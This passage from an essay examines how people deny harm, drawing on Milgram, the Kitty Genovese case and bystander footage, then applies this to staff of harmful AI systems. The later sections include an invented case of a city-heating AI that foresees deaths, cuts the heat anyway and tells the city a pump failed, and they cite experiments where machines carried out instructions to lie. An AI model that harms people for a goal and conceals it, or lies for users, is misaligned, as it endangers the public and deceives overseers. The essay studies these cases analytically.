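People left information hidden almost as often when choosing between two charities, where they had no selfishness to excuse, as when their own money was at stake. Perhaps they disliked weighing fairness against efficiency. A third of those who didn't look when their own money was at stake didn't look in the other two situations either, which suggests they weren't paying much attention.

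Only 21 per cent of the people who didn't look in the first situation behaved as the excuse theory predicts. They avoided the information only when their own money was at stake, and they had been generous when they had full information. Another group also avoided the information only in that situation but was selfish even with full information. These people may have found the charity's payoff irrelevant, in which case they had nothing to deny.

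The figure of 21 per cent is rough and may understate wilful ignorance, because people who dropped out were less generous and less conscientious than those who stayed, and participants looked more often as the study went on. Many people are just inattentive, even when the information is one click away, so failing to read an available report doesn't show that someone secretly fears what is in it.

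People may also not need an excuse if they don't think the act is wrong. *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* (2021) tests the same idea with bribery and does not find the effect. According to its introduction, taking the largest bribe may not seriously violate any norm in some settings. A person in such a setting could look at the consequences and still take the money.

### Changing the label

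Interpretive denial is hard to identify in a survey, though it is easy to imitate. Suppose researchers give two groups the same account of how a government treats a prisoner, but tell only one group that the government calls him a terrorist. If that group is less willing to sign a petition for him, some of its members may be using the label to avoid an unpleasant conclusion. Others may believe the government and decide that he is dangerous. Even if the charge is false, they are reasoning from a claim about the facts, not just from a new name for his treatment.

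Polls about torture have a similar problem. People who accept "harsh interrogation" but reject "torture" may be picturing a sleepless night in one case and a beating in the other. Pollsters would do better to describe exactly what the interrogators did, whichever name the question uses, and to ask what respondents would call the same treatment of their own country's soldiers.

Researchers can also keep the act the same and change its stated purpose. Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022), in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, asked 198 postgraduates in Britain to look at photographs of 30 groups of people and choose an insulting adjective for each. The first photograph showed the Ku Klux Klan and the last showed a family walking in a park, so the task grew steadily more unpleasant. Participants could stop at any time. Half thought a neuroscience group was running the study, and half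 thought a social science group was.

The neuroscience participants got through 22.8 photographs on average and the social science participants 18.1. A second experiment produced the same kind of difference, but a third did not. Birney and colleagues suggest that by late 2020 the pandemic had made social science seem more important. This is possible, but they thought of it after seeing the result.

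The first two experiments suggest that people will go further with something distasteful if it seems to serve a respectable purpose. They are weak evidence of interpretive denial, because the participants could still see the insults as insults. They may have thought, correctly, that calling a family in a photograph "arrogant" did no harm.

### Milgram's volunteers

Birney and colleagues based their task on the most famous experiments about harming a stranger, which the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran in the early 1960s. Milgram recruited people for what he said was research on punishment and learning. Each volunteer, as the "teacher", had to give a man in another room an electric shock whenever he got a memory question wrong. The shocks rose in 30 steps of 15 volts, to an apparently lethal 450. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 volunteers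 (65 per cent) continued to 450 volts.

Milgram thought people facing an authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and no longer feel responsible. This would be close to implicatory denial, since the volunteer believes the man is in pain but treats it as the experimenter's responsibility.

There are good reasons to doubt this explanation. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, an open textbook chapter, reports that many participants in such experiments tried to help the learner by stressing the correct answers or saying them louder. People who had stopped caring about the learner wouldn't have done this. Milgram also asked his volunteers afterwards to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering between themselves, the experimenter and the learner. Those who had obeyed fully gave the experimenter only slightly more responsibility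 than they gave themselves. However, they may have felt less responsible while pressing the switches.

The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher have proposed an alternative explanation, "engaged followership". In their view, the volunteers continued because they believed in the scientific project and trusted the man running it. They had reservations but thought that, on balance, they were doing the right thing. Milgram wrote in his notebooks that people had come to the laboratory to contribute to important research, not to form a relationship with the learner.

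Birney and colleagues, who include Haslam and Reicher, cite several findings in support of this view. Obedience fell to 48 per cent when Milgram moved the experiment from Yale University to commercial premises in Bridgeport, and to 20 per cent when the experimenter had no academic affiliation. In recorded interviews after the experiment, 11 of 46 participants said without prompting that they had continued because they thought the research was important. Haslam also told the University of Queensland (2014) that, in a later study, appealing to the value of the science kept people going more effectively than giving them an order.

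Some of this evidence is weak. With about 40 people in each group, a fall from 65 to 48 per cent could easily be chance. The other 35 interviewees did not volunteer the explanation, and those who did had just given a man what they believed were dangerous shocks and then had to explain themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, point out that "I did it for science" may have been a way of protecting their self-esteem. If so, it was an excuse rather than their reason for continuing.

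Grzyb and Doliński also object that the later study took place online and did not require anyone to harm a victim. The best test would change the purpose of the experiment but keep the shock machine. Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025) did this in *Doubting the power of prestige*, presenting the same procedure to some people as science and to others as marketing research, either inside or outside a university. Neither the purpose nor the place made a significant difference to obedience, which was close to Milgram's levels.

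This is a serious problem for engaged followership, but it doesn't refute the theory. Modern versions of Milgram's experiment stop at 150 volts for ethical reasons, and a belief in science might matter more at 300 volts, when volunteers have a stronger reason to stop.

The argument over the experimenter's wording is also unsettled, and both sides seem reasonable. He had four set phrases for volunteers who hesitated, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". Critics of Milgram note that the first three often worked, while the fourth, the only real order, always led to refusal. They conclude that people weren't obeying orders at all. Grzyb and Dolinski reply that a polite request from an authority can still be an order, and that the fourth phrase contradicted a promise that people could leave at any time.

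A more ordinary motive, reluctance to confront the experimenter, may account for much of the obedience. Milgram noticed that volunteers dreaded seeming arrogant or rude if they openly refused to continue. Grzyb and Dolinski cite a comparison of his many versions of the experiment. An average of 11 per cent of volunteers completed the shocks in versions where they could stop without confronting the experimenter directly, compared with 55 per cent in versions where they could not. The versions differed in other ways too, but this gap is very large.

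Volunteers who went to 450 volts could have done so in several states of mind. Those who told themselves that the experimenter was responsible were in implicatory denial. Those who thought the research was worth the man's pain were close to endorsement, and to what Giner Sorolla, Leidner and Castano call morality shifting, in which harming someone comes to seem like a duty. A volunteer who knew it was wrong but couldn't bear to make a scene was weak, and may not have denied anything.

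Others may not have believed that they were hurting anyone. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (Lönnqvist, 2026) reviews archival research suggesting that many of Milgram's volunteers doubted the shocks were real. According to this research, interviewers also pressed people to explain themselves in terms of obedience, and Milgram edited his teaching film to feature the most obedient volunteers. Lönnqvist argues that social psychology has favoured gloomy stories like this because they attract attention and make psychologists seem necessary. The doubts about the shocks matter more here, because a volunteer who correctly guessed that the man was acting had no harm to deny.

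Grzyb and Dolinski tried to make it harder for people to disown the victim. In their experiment in Poland, 40 of 80 participants first spent about eight minutes teaching the learner his pairs of syllables, while the other 40 only tested him. Of those who had taught him, 77.5 per cent went on to 150 volts, compared with 90 per cent of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and their Bayesian analysis gave some support to there being no difference. The experimenter had to urge on the participants who had taught the learner more often. Knowing the victim a little seems to have made people more uncomfortable, but most still continued.

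### Kitty Genovese and the street cameras

The bystander research Cohen drew on also began with a story that was partly wrong. On 13 March 1964 Winston Moseley murdered Kitty Genovese near her home in Queens, New York. Two weeks later the New York Times reported that 38 respectable citizens had watched him attack her three times over more than half an hour, and that nobody had phoned the police until she was dead.

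In *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, Manning, Levine and Collins (2007) compared the story of the murder with the trial records. Genovese's killer, Winston Moseley, attacked her twice. Five neighbours testified. Three had seen Genovese and Moseley together, but none of the three reported seeing a stabbing. One of them, Robert Mozer, shouted loudly enough to scare Moseley off. Genovese then got up and walked unsteadily round the corner, out of the witnesses' sight. The second, fatal attack was in a stairwell, where only one known witness could have seen it.

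Some neighbours said long afterwards that they or their relatives had called the police after the first attack, but these claims are hard to check. One neighbour, Sophie Farrar, did phone the police and rush to Genovese's side when she heard what had happened, and Genovese was still alive when the police arrived.

Some of the neighbours were at fault. Charles Skoller, an assistant district attorney, thought more than 38 people might have heard the screams. He said prosecutors kept two witnesses out of court because their "horrible conduct" could have distracted the jury. But it is hard to tell who was in denial. Irene Frost looked out, saw a man and a woman standing close together and not fighting, and went back to bed. She may have chosen the more comfortable interpretation or just described what she saw.

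The newspaper story prompted the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley to stage emergencies in the laboratory. They found that a person is less likely to help when others are present, partly because each can leave it to someone else. Cohen's passenger makes this excuse when he watches a mugging on the underground. Regardless of what happened in Queens, Manning and colleagues accept the "bystander effect" that Latané and Darley found as one of the most robust findings in psychology.

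But a victim cares whether anyone will help. Suppose a lone witness would help 70 per cent of the time, and each member of a crowd of 16 would help only 20 per cent of the time. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of the 16 helps is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97 per cent, so the victim is much better off with the crowd.

In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues analysed 219 street-camera recordings of real conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. Intervening meant making calming gestures, standing between the two people in conflict, pulling an aggressor away, consoling a victim or giving practical help. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 per cent of the conflicts. The rate did not differ significantly between the three cities, and someone was more likely to intervene when more people were present. Earlier studies, which relied on police files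 or on observers in bars, had found rates from 11 to 74 per cent.

In the recordings, an average of 16.3 bystanders were present and 3.8 of them intervened, or about 23 per cent, so most did not. The others may have been afraid, or may have seen that someone was already dealing with the fight. It would be unfair to call them all deniers, since stopping a fight does not require every bystander to step in.

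The conflicts also ranged from animated disagreements to serious violence, and calming an argument is less dangerous than stopping a stabbing. Philpot and colleagues counted everyone except the two main opponents as a bystander, so some helpers were probably friends. PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10* notes that the areas had many bars and nightclubs, so some bystanders may have been drunk, which could have made them bolder.

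Later research mostly supports the more hopeful picture. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* (2025) reviews studies of such footage in which danger did not affect whether bystanders stepped in, and few who did became victims. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which the bystander effect did not hold for violent or dangerous emergencies, and other people's presence could even make someone more likely to help. When people can plainly see one person attacking another, implicatory denial seems less common than the story of the 38 witnesses suggested.

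### From six dollars to mass murder

The recordings are good evidence that bystanders will break up a street fight, but only weak evidence that they will obstruct a state. A street fight is over in minutes, and everyone can see who is getting hurt. The passengers on Luise Solmitz's train in Hamburg could see people being deported, but not what would happen to them on arrival. The passengers also faced a government that could send them to a camp, whereas the bystanders in the recordings usually faced a couple of angry strangers. When police officers killed George Floyd in Minneapolis in 2020, bystanders pleaded with the officers and filmed them but could not save him.

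The hidden-information game is even further from atrocity, since a player can cost a stranger at most four dollars. It isn't clear whether people would be more or less willing to find out about the harm if it were much worse. Someone who won't click a button to protect a stranger's four dollars might well click it to save a life. But learning that you have helped to kill people is far more painful than learning that you have been a little stingy, so people also have a much stronger motive not to find out. Raising the stakes in the game ten or a hundred times would not settle the question, because losing even a lot of money is not like being murdered.

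Milgram's experiment comes closer, because most volunteers had reason to think they were hurting someone. Yet they had very little reason to stay. In Grzyb and Dolinski's version, the researchers paid people a little over $20 before the shocks began and told them at least three times that they could leave and keep the money. Nine out of ten of those who only tested the learner still went on to 150 volts. An official or engineer who leaves a harmful project may lose a salary, a career and most of their friends, so the pressure to continue is usually much greater outside the laboratory.

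However, the volunteers had to decide within seconds, with the experimenter sitting about three metres away. Udo Klausa, the administrator of Będzin county, had months, so he had time to find a way to leave his role or a better excuse for staying.

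## Which form of denial people helping a harmful AI system would practise

An engineer who discovered that an AI system was seriously hurting people would probably have months, as Klausa did, to leave or find an excuse for staying. Nobody has studied people in that position. The closest evidence about AI comes from milder cases, such as cheating for small sums or campaigning to keep a favourite chatbot, and from a deadly strike on a school in which AI's role is still unsettled. A forecast has to combine this evidence with what people said about earlier atrocities.

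### Who counts as a helper

Helpers are people who keep supporting a harmful project after evidence of the harm has reached them. This excludes a technician who repairs the cooling in a data centre and has heard nothing about any harm. It includes someone who received an incident report and left it unread, since they could have read it, and an engineer who stays only to build a better off switch. A helper is therefore not necessarily in denial, or even doing wrong.

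Which form of denial helpers can plausibly use depends a great deal on how visible the harm is. Hundreds of people would notice if an AI system cut the power to a hospital, but if it wrongly refused thousands of benefit claims, each claimant might put the refusal down to bad luck. It also depends on whether people agree on what to call the harm, because a helper can't easily use a milder name once everyone else has settled on a harsh one.

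A helper who leaves may lose a salary, unvested shares, a visa or most of their friends. Other helpers would have little to lose and would need fewer excuses because they could simply leave.

The last condition is whether the helper shares the system's aims. This can mean wanting the outcome that does the harm, in which case the helper has nothing to deny. It can also mean believing in what the project is supposed to do, such as curing diseases. An engineer who shares the aims only in this sense may be horrified by what the system actually does, and so still has something to deny.

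### "The logs could be fake"

The case for expecting literal denial is that AI systems are hard to understand. Even the engineers who build a large model often cannot say why it produced a particular output, and a company that rents computers to the model knows far less. Evidence is also easier to forge, because anyone can now use AI to make a convincing log file, screenshot or recording in a few minutes. Visser 't Hooft thought the first reports of German atrocities were propaganda, and a spokesperson shown a leaked log would have better grounds for suspicion than he did.

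Sometimes the people in charge may not know whether AI was involved. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes the US military as saying it has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific airstrikes. If this is true, a contractor who says "we don't know if our software was involved" could well be telling the truth.

But the opacity of neural networks makes only some kinds of literal denial harder to disprove. People can count the dead after a blackout without understanding how a neural network works. Literal denial would be easiest where few outsiders had witnessed the harm, as with the gas chambers.

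Engineers also have little excuse for dismissing a leaked log as a forgery, because they can often compare it with the original. Investors and government officials usually can't make that comparison, so literal denial should be more common among helpers who are far from the system, and many of their denials would be true.

### Statements after the Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 dead. US forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that runs on Palantir software.

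Reporters soon asked the companies involved about their part in the strike. Maven ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg in June that the strike was "a really terrible thing to happen" and that he did not know what role Claude had played. He added that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter piece that relays Bloomberg's reporting.

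The facts are still unsettled, so it would be a mistake to classify "I don't know" as literal denial and "we are not responsible for the data" as implicatory denial. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Pentagon investigators blamed old intelligence, stale satellite pictures and reliance on AI-assisted targeting, but O'Connor notes that the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* describes an analysis that blames outdated data and a rushed, software-supported process rather than a language model. Claude was also not the only model in use. Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk’s Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes* cites a government legal brief saying that the Pentagon also used Grok in Project Maven.

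Amodei may therefore have been telling the truth. Whether Palantir's statement was true depends on whether spotting bad data was part of its job, which an inquiry would have to establish. After the strike, the company added functions to Maven for flagging inconsistent intelligence. This doesn't prove fault, though it looks like an admission. Companies often improve a product after an accident they did not cause, and American courts generally don't let juries treat such changes as proof of fault.

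The point about human decisions is harder to assess. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to check that a target is legitimate. A person may make the final decision in every case without having time to make it properly. If so, Amodei's statement would be accurate but less reassuring than it sounds.

The US government's wording deserves more suspicion, because the government could find out whose missiles hit the school far more easily than Anthropic could find out what Claude had done. Airwars notes that, as of June, officials had not admitted causing civilian harm and had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on a nearby base.

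The company statements would look worse if records later showed that the speakers knew of a failure at the time, or if a company could have found out and chose not to. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". A company can honestly say "we don't know" for a while, but saying so becomes less innocent if it never tries to find out.

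### Fault, misuse or intention

People who agree on the facts of an AI system's harmful act can still describe it differently. They may call it a malfunction if the system failed to do what its designers wanted, misuse if a person directed it to do harm, or intentional if the system pursued the harm as a goal or accepted it in pursuit of another goal. Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether AI systems have intentions, so a helper who says "it malfunctioned" is taking a position that many sensible people hold, which makes interpretive denial unusually comfortable.

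Inquiries that might settle the matter are slow. Nearly nine months after the Minab strike, the official findings were still secret. If a harmful AI system kept running for that long, the people helping it could describe each new incident as another fault.

However, "fault" is a weaker excuse than it seems, because people also switch off machines that are merely faulty. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 after its flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing gave pilots new instructions and worked on a software fix, and the other aircraft kept flying because people believed pilots could manage the fault until the fix arrived. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, and regulators around the world grounded the type within days, though nobody thought the software had meant to kill anyone.

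A helper who calls a deadly act a malfunction must also explain why the system is still running. They would probably say that the problem is rare or that engineers are already fixing it. We can check these claims more easily than claims about a machine's intentions, for example by seeing whether the next fix works.

Some experiments suggest that AI also makes it easier for people to describe their own conduct in milder terms. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants could profit from a machine's false reports. In one task, they saw the result of a die roll and earned more if the machine reported a higher number. Some gave the machine explicit instructions, while others gave it examples to learn from or set it to prioritise either honesty or profit.

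According to an earlier version of the study, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, people asked for more cheating when they could give the machine examples or general goals instead of telling it exactly what to do. This was true whether they chose to delegate or had to, so the explanation can't just be that cheats like to delegate.

If the participants had cared only about the money, the method should have made no difference, since an explicit order to report a six every time would have paid best. They seem to have preferred not to spell out the lie. But some may not have realised what the machine would do with a general goal, and others might have thought that a setting for profit must be allowed because the researchers had provided it. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes one participant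 who clearly did understand. This person told the AI to do what it thought was right, then added "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

A participant who chose "profit" can truthfully say "I never told it to lie". If they mean that they only set a goal, the statement is interpretive denial. If they accept that they caused a lie but think the machine is to blame, it is implicatory denial. We can't tell from the choices alone which form of denial a participant is practising.

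Köbis and colleagues also found that machines were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully unethical instructions. Specific prohibitions made the machines comply less often, but usually did not stop them. Newer models may refuse more. When a human subordinate refuses, the manager learns how someone else sees the order, but loses that information when a machine complies. Trapp heard roughly a dozen refusals at Józefów, while a manager who gives the same kind of order to software might hear none.

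These experiments cover only one side of the relationship. As *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) explains, earlier work by Köbis treats AI as a partner or delegate that lets people gain from wrongdoing while keeping their distance from it. An engineer who maintains a harmful system may instead be doing a small part of something that the system directs. Milgram's volunteers were closer to the engineer's position, although their instructions came from a man in the same room.

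### "Someone else would build it"

Once people agree about what happened and what to call it, a helper who wants to stay needs an implicatory denial. Two such denials, "someone else would build it" and "I only do my part", are already common in technical work. The second resembles Klausa's "only administration". It would often be accurate, since a large AI project divides its work among hundreds of people, but someone who does only one part can still know what the whole project is doing.

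"Someone else would build it" is the better argument. Suppose a harmful system needs at least 20 of the 30 people who know how to maintain it. Ten people could leave, one after another, and each could truthfully say that leaving would not stop the system. But if any eleven left together, only 19 would remain and the system would fail, so the excuse is false for them as a group.

Whether this excuse counts as denial depends on what the helper knows about other people's views. Longerich thought that the Nazi dictatorship kept Germans from finding out whether strangers shared their views, but engineers at a company can usually ask a few colleagues. If an engineer suspects that ten others feel the same way and deliberately avoids asking them, that silence makes the excuse true.

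Many AI researchers already see serious danger in advanced AI. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. They had recently published in the field's leading venues, so they were evidently still working in it. Employees at AI companies have doubts too. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, mentions an Axios report with more than two dozen sources familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that the companies' newest internal models had led employees to ask whether some systems could be safe to release at all.

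These people are not helpers in the sense used here, because the harm they worry about has not happened. Those who explain why they stay often say that they can reduce the risk from inside and that less careful people would replace them. Anthropic has defended its existence similarly, arguing that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for safety-minded developers to be among the leaders. Someone who believes this and works on safety accepts that the danger is real and is acting on it, which is much closer to acknowledgement than to denial.

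The same argument can be true or false even in terrible circumstances. Schöningh promised his wife a resettlement without cruelty, but his office still selected people for the death camp. In the same part of occupied Poland, Berthold Beitz, a young oil-company manager, saved several hundred Jews by claiming them as essential workers, and he could have named the people who were alive because he had stayed.

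For an AI worker, the equivalent would be a specific danger they had removed or a release they had delayed. It would also help to know what would make them resign. If no result could persuade them to go, "I can do more from inside" is probably not their real reason. The answer is more useful if they write it down before anything goes wrong, when setting a strict limit requires no sacrifice.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

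Some people have publicly defended an AI model that others accuse of doing serious harm. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI temporarily brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. The protests returned in early 2026, when OpenAI announced that developers would lose access to the model.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of several generations of OpenAI's models, says the protesters called GPT-4o a companion, a substitute for a therapist and a source of emotional support, and found its successors "cold" and "soulless". The study suggests seeing the protests as a kind of grief at losing something people were attached to. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), titled after a user's plea, analyses 1,482 posts from 6 to 14 August 2025.

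As with the deportations, what people could have known depends on the date. In late August 2025 the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that the model had encouraged him, and more families sued in November. The people who posted between 6 and 14 August cannot have been dismissing these lawsuits, because none had been filed yet, but those who took part in 2026 could have known about them.

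*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorts a much larger set of about 57,000 posts by subject. The two most common subjects were opinions of how the company had behaved (8,787 posts) and people's own experiences with GPT-4o (8,548), which together make up 30 per cent of the total. Another 5,439 posts were about what made the model special.

Most of these reasons are not denials. "It got me through my divorce" may be true even if the model harmed someone else. It becomes a denial if the speaker concludes that the lawsuits must be false (literal denial) or that other people's deaths are no reason to change anything (implicatory denial). Some users may also have weighed the harm fairly and decided that taking the model away would hurt more people than keeping it. Counts of subjects can't show how many users thought in each of these ways, but they suggest that when people are fond of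 an AI system, much of their defence of it will be about something other than the harm.

### People who would welcome it

Some helpers might need no denial because they wanted AI to take over. Mills (2026) gives some support for this in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, Mills reported in November that some Anthropic employees broadly agree that people will "safely hand over authority" to superintelligent AI, and that in many cases people should do so rather than struggle to stay in charge. Mills does not say how many employees hold this view.

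An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often spoken in favour of human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Castro quotes Amodei calling it "absurd" to suggest that he thought people should surrender their free will to AI. He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he distinguishes letting AI govern, which he opposes, from letting it carry out a whole task, such as designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its story.

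People can also expect a handover without wanting one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that the idea was extremely common in AI safety circles, but that people "don't always think it's good".

If Mills's report is right, even the employees it describes do not endorse harm, because they favour handing over control only if it is done "safely". A system that took control and killed people would break that condition. These employees might then have more to deny than colleagues who had always opposed the handover, because they had argued for it. They would be tempted to call the deaths the early difficulties of a necessary change, which is interpretive denial.

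A few people go further and argue that humanity should prepare for AI to succeed it and should not resist. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argued this in a 2023 talk, though he was not recommending that anyone be hurt. A helper who accepted the same conclusion and did not care what happened to people in the process would have nothing to deny in private. In public, they might still use euphemisms, as Himmler did when he wrote "evacuation" in his notes.

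Such people are probably rare, but nobody has good figures. Surveys of researchers cover how likely a catastrophe is much more often than whether some would welcome it.

### An engineer and the heating logs

Suppose an engineer called Nina maintains the records of an AI system that runs a city's heating. She finds an entry showing that the system shut off the heat to four streets for nine hours on a night when it was −18°C. She says it must be a logging fault.

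This is sensible. If 49 of every 50 alarming entries in her records turn out to be faults, the chance that this one is real is 2 per cent. On Tuesday she learns that ambulance calls from those streets tripled that night. If that is 20 times as likely when the heat has really gone off, the odds rise from 1:49 to 20:49, a chance of about 29 per cent. On Wednesday a friend at the hospital tells her that eleven old people from the same streets came in with hypothermia. If that is also 20 times as likely when the heat has gone off, the odds rise to 400:49, a chance of about 89 per cent.

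When she said "It's a logging fault" on Monday, she was making an honest guess. If she still says so on Wednesday, it is literal denial. If she avoided her friend because she suspected what the friend would tell her, it is wilful ignorance. But the calculation assumes that the three pieces of evidence are independent. If all three had reached her in one anonymous leak, a single forger could have invented them all, and she could reasonably have remained doubtful.

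On Friday Nina finds that the system forecast between 9 and 14 deaths, turned off the heat anyway, and then told the city that a pump had failed. Her manager calls this a "specification problem", meaning that the designers told the system to save fuel but didn't say clearly enough what it must never do to save it. The manager may be right, and Nina starts to use the same phrase.

We could ask her what she would call it if a rival company's system had done the same. We could also ask whether she wants the system turned off, since a specification problem that kills people is a good enough reason to do so. If she says the system should run until a fix due in February, the phrase "specification problem" functions as a denial.

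The company installs the fix. In March the system does the same thing in another district, and an outside inquiry concludes that the system accepted the deaths as a trade-off and hid them. Nina doesn't dispute the report. She says that her team only keeps the records, and that if she left, the company would hire someone who wouldn't even read them. She may be right about her replacement, but she has now read the records twice without telling anyone outside the company, so a replacement who didn't read them would have made little difference.

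She might instead say that she has two children and that her visa depends on the job. That is candid, and it is not denial if she also accepts that she ought to report what she knows. If she told a reporter that she had seen nothing and then told a colleague everything an hour later, she would have lied to the reporter, as Bentz lied to outsiders about the atrocities in Poland. Or she might have gone to the city council on that first Wednesday.

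Nina's excuses change in a tidy order because her case is invented. The counts of arguments about climate change gave little evidence that individuals go through the forms one after another, and a real engineer might start with "I only keep the records."

### Predictions

The table covers helpers who do not want the harm. Its predictions are about what most of them would say in an anonymous survey or to someone they trust. In public, literal denial should be more common in every row, because a company that admits the facts may have to pay damages.

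| Harm | Name for it | Cost of leaving | Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to see | Disputed | Low | Honest ignorance; most look when they can | Most refuse a free, private look at the evidence |
| Hard to see | Disputed | High | Wilful ignorance, and "nobody knows what really happened" | They read incident reports as often as people with little to lose |
| Hard to see | Agreed | Low | Honest ignorance; most leave once convinced | Most accept the facts and stay |
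| Hard to see | Agreed | High | Literal denial, since no milder name is available | Most concede the facts and offer an excuse |
| Easy to see | Disputed | Low | Honest disagreement; many leave when an inquiry settles it | Departures do not rise after the inquiry |
| Easy to see | Disputed | High | Interpretive denial: "a fault, and we are fixing it" | They use the same name when a rival's system does it |
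| Easy to see | Agreed | Low | Most leave; the rest make implicatory denials | Most stay |
| Easy to see | Agreed | High | Implicatory denial, mixed with candid talk of money and fear | Most still dispute the facts or the name |

The first row relies on the hidden-information game, in which about 60 per cent of people did look at the information. The predictions about leaving are less certain, because nine out of ten people in Grzyb and Dolinski's experiment kept giving shocks even though they would have lost nothing by walking out.

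Helpers who believe in the project's declared purpose will probably keep using milder names longer than colleagues who are there for the pay. This prediction is wrong if both groups start using the harsher name at the same time. It is one of the less certain predictions, because Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues found that a scientific purpose made no significant difference to obedience.

The other three conditions should matter very little for helpers who want the harm or do not mind it. In all eight combinations of those conditions, these helpers should admit the facts in private and defend them. If they disputed the facts in anonymous interviews about as often as everyone else, then either they were less committed than they seemed or they had a reason for denial after all.

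A serious harm from an AI system would probably be in dispute for at least the first few months. The engineers and managers closest to it could see what had happened and would have a lot to lose, so interpretive denial is the best guess for them. Those who stayed after an inquiry had settled the matter would mostly turn to implicatory denial. People further away, such as investors and the companies that rent out computers, would more often say they didn't know, which would be true for many of them at first.

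A company could test part of this now. It could give 400 employees the same account of a real AI incident, telling half that it happened at their own company and half that it happened at a competitor. It could then ask whether the incident was a minor fault and whether the system should have kept running. With 200 people in each group, a gap of 15 percentage points would be hard to attribute to chance. The incident would have to be obscure enough that nobody recognised it.
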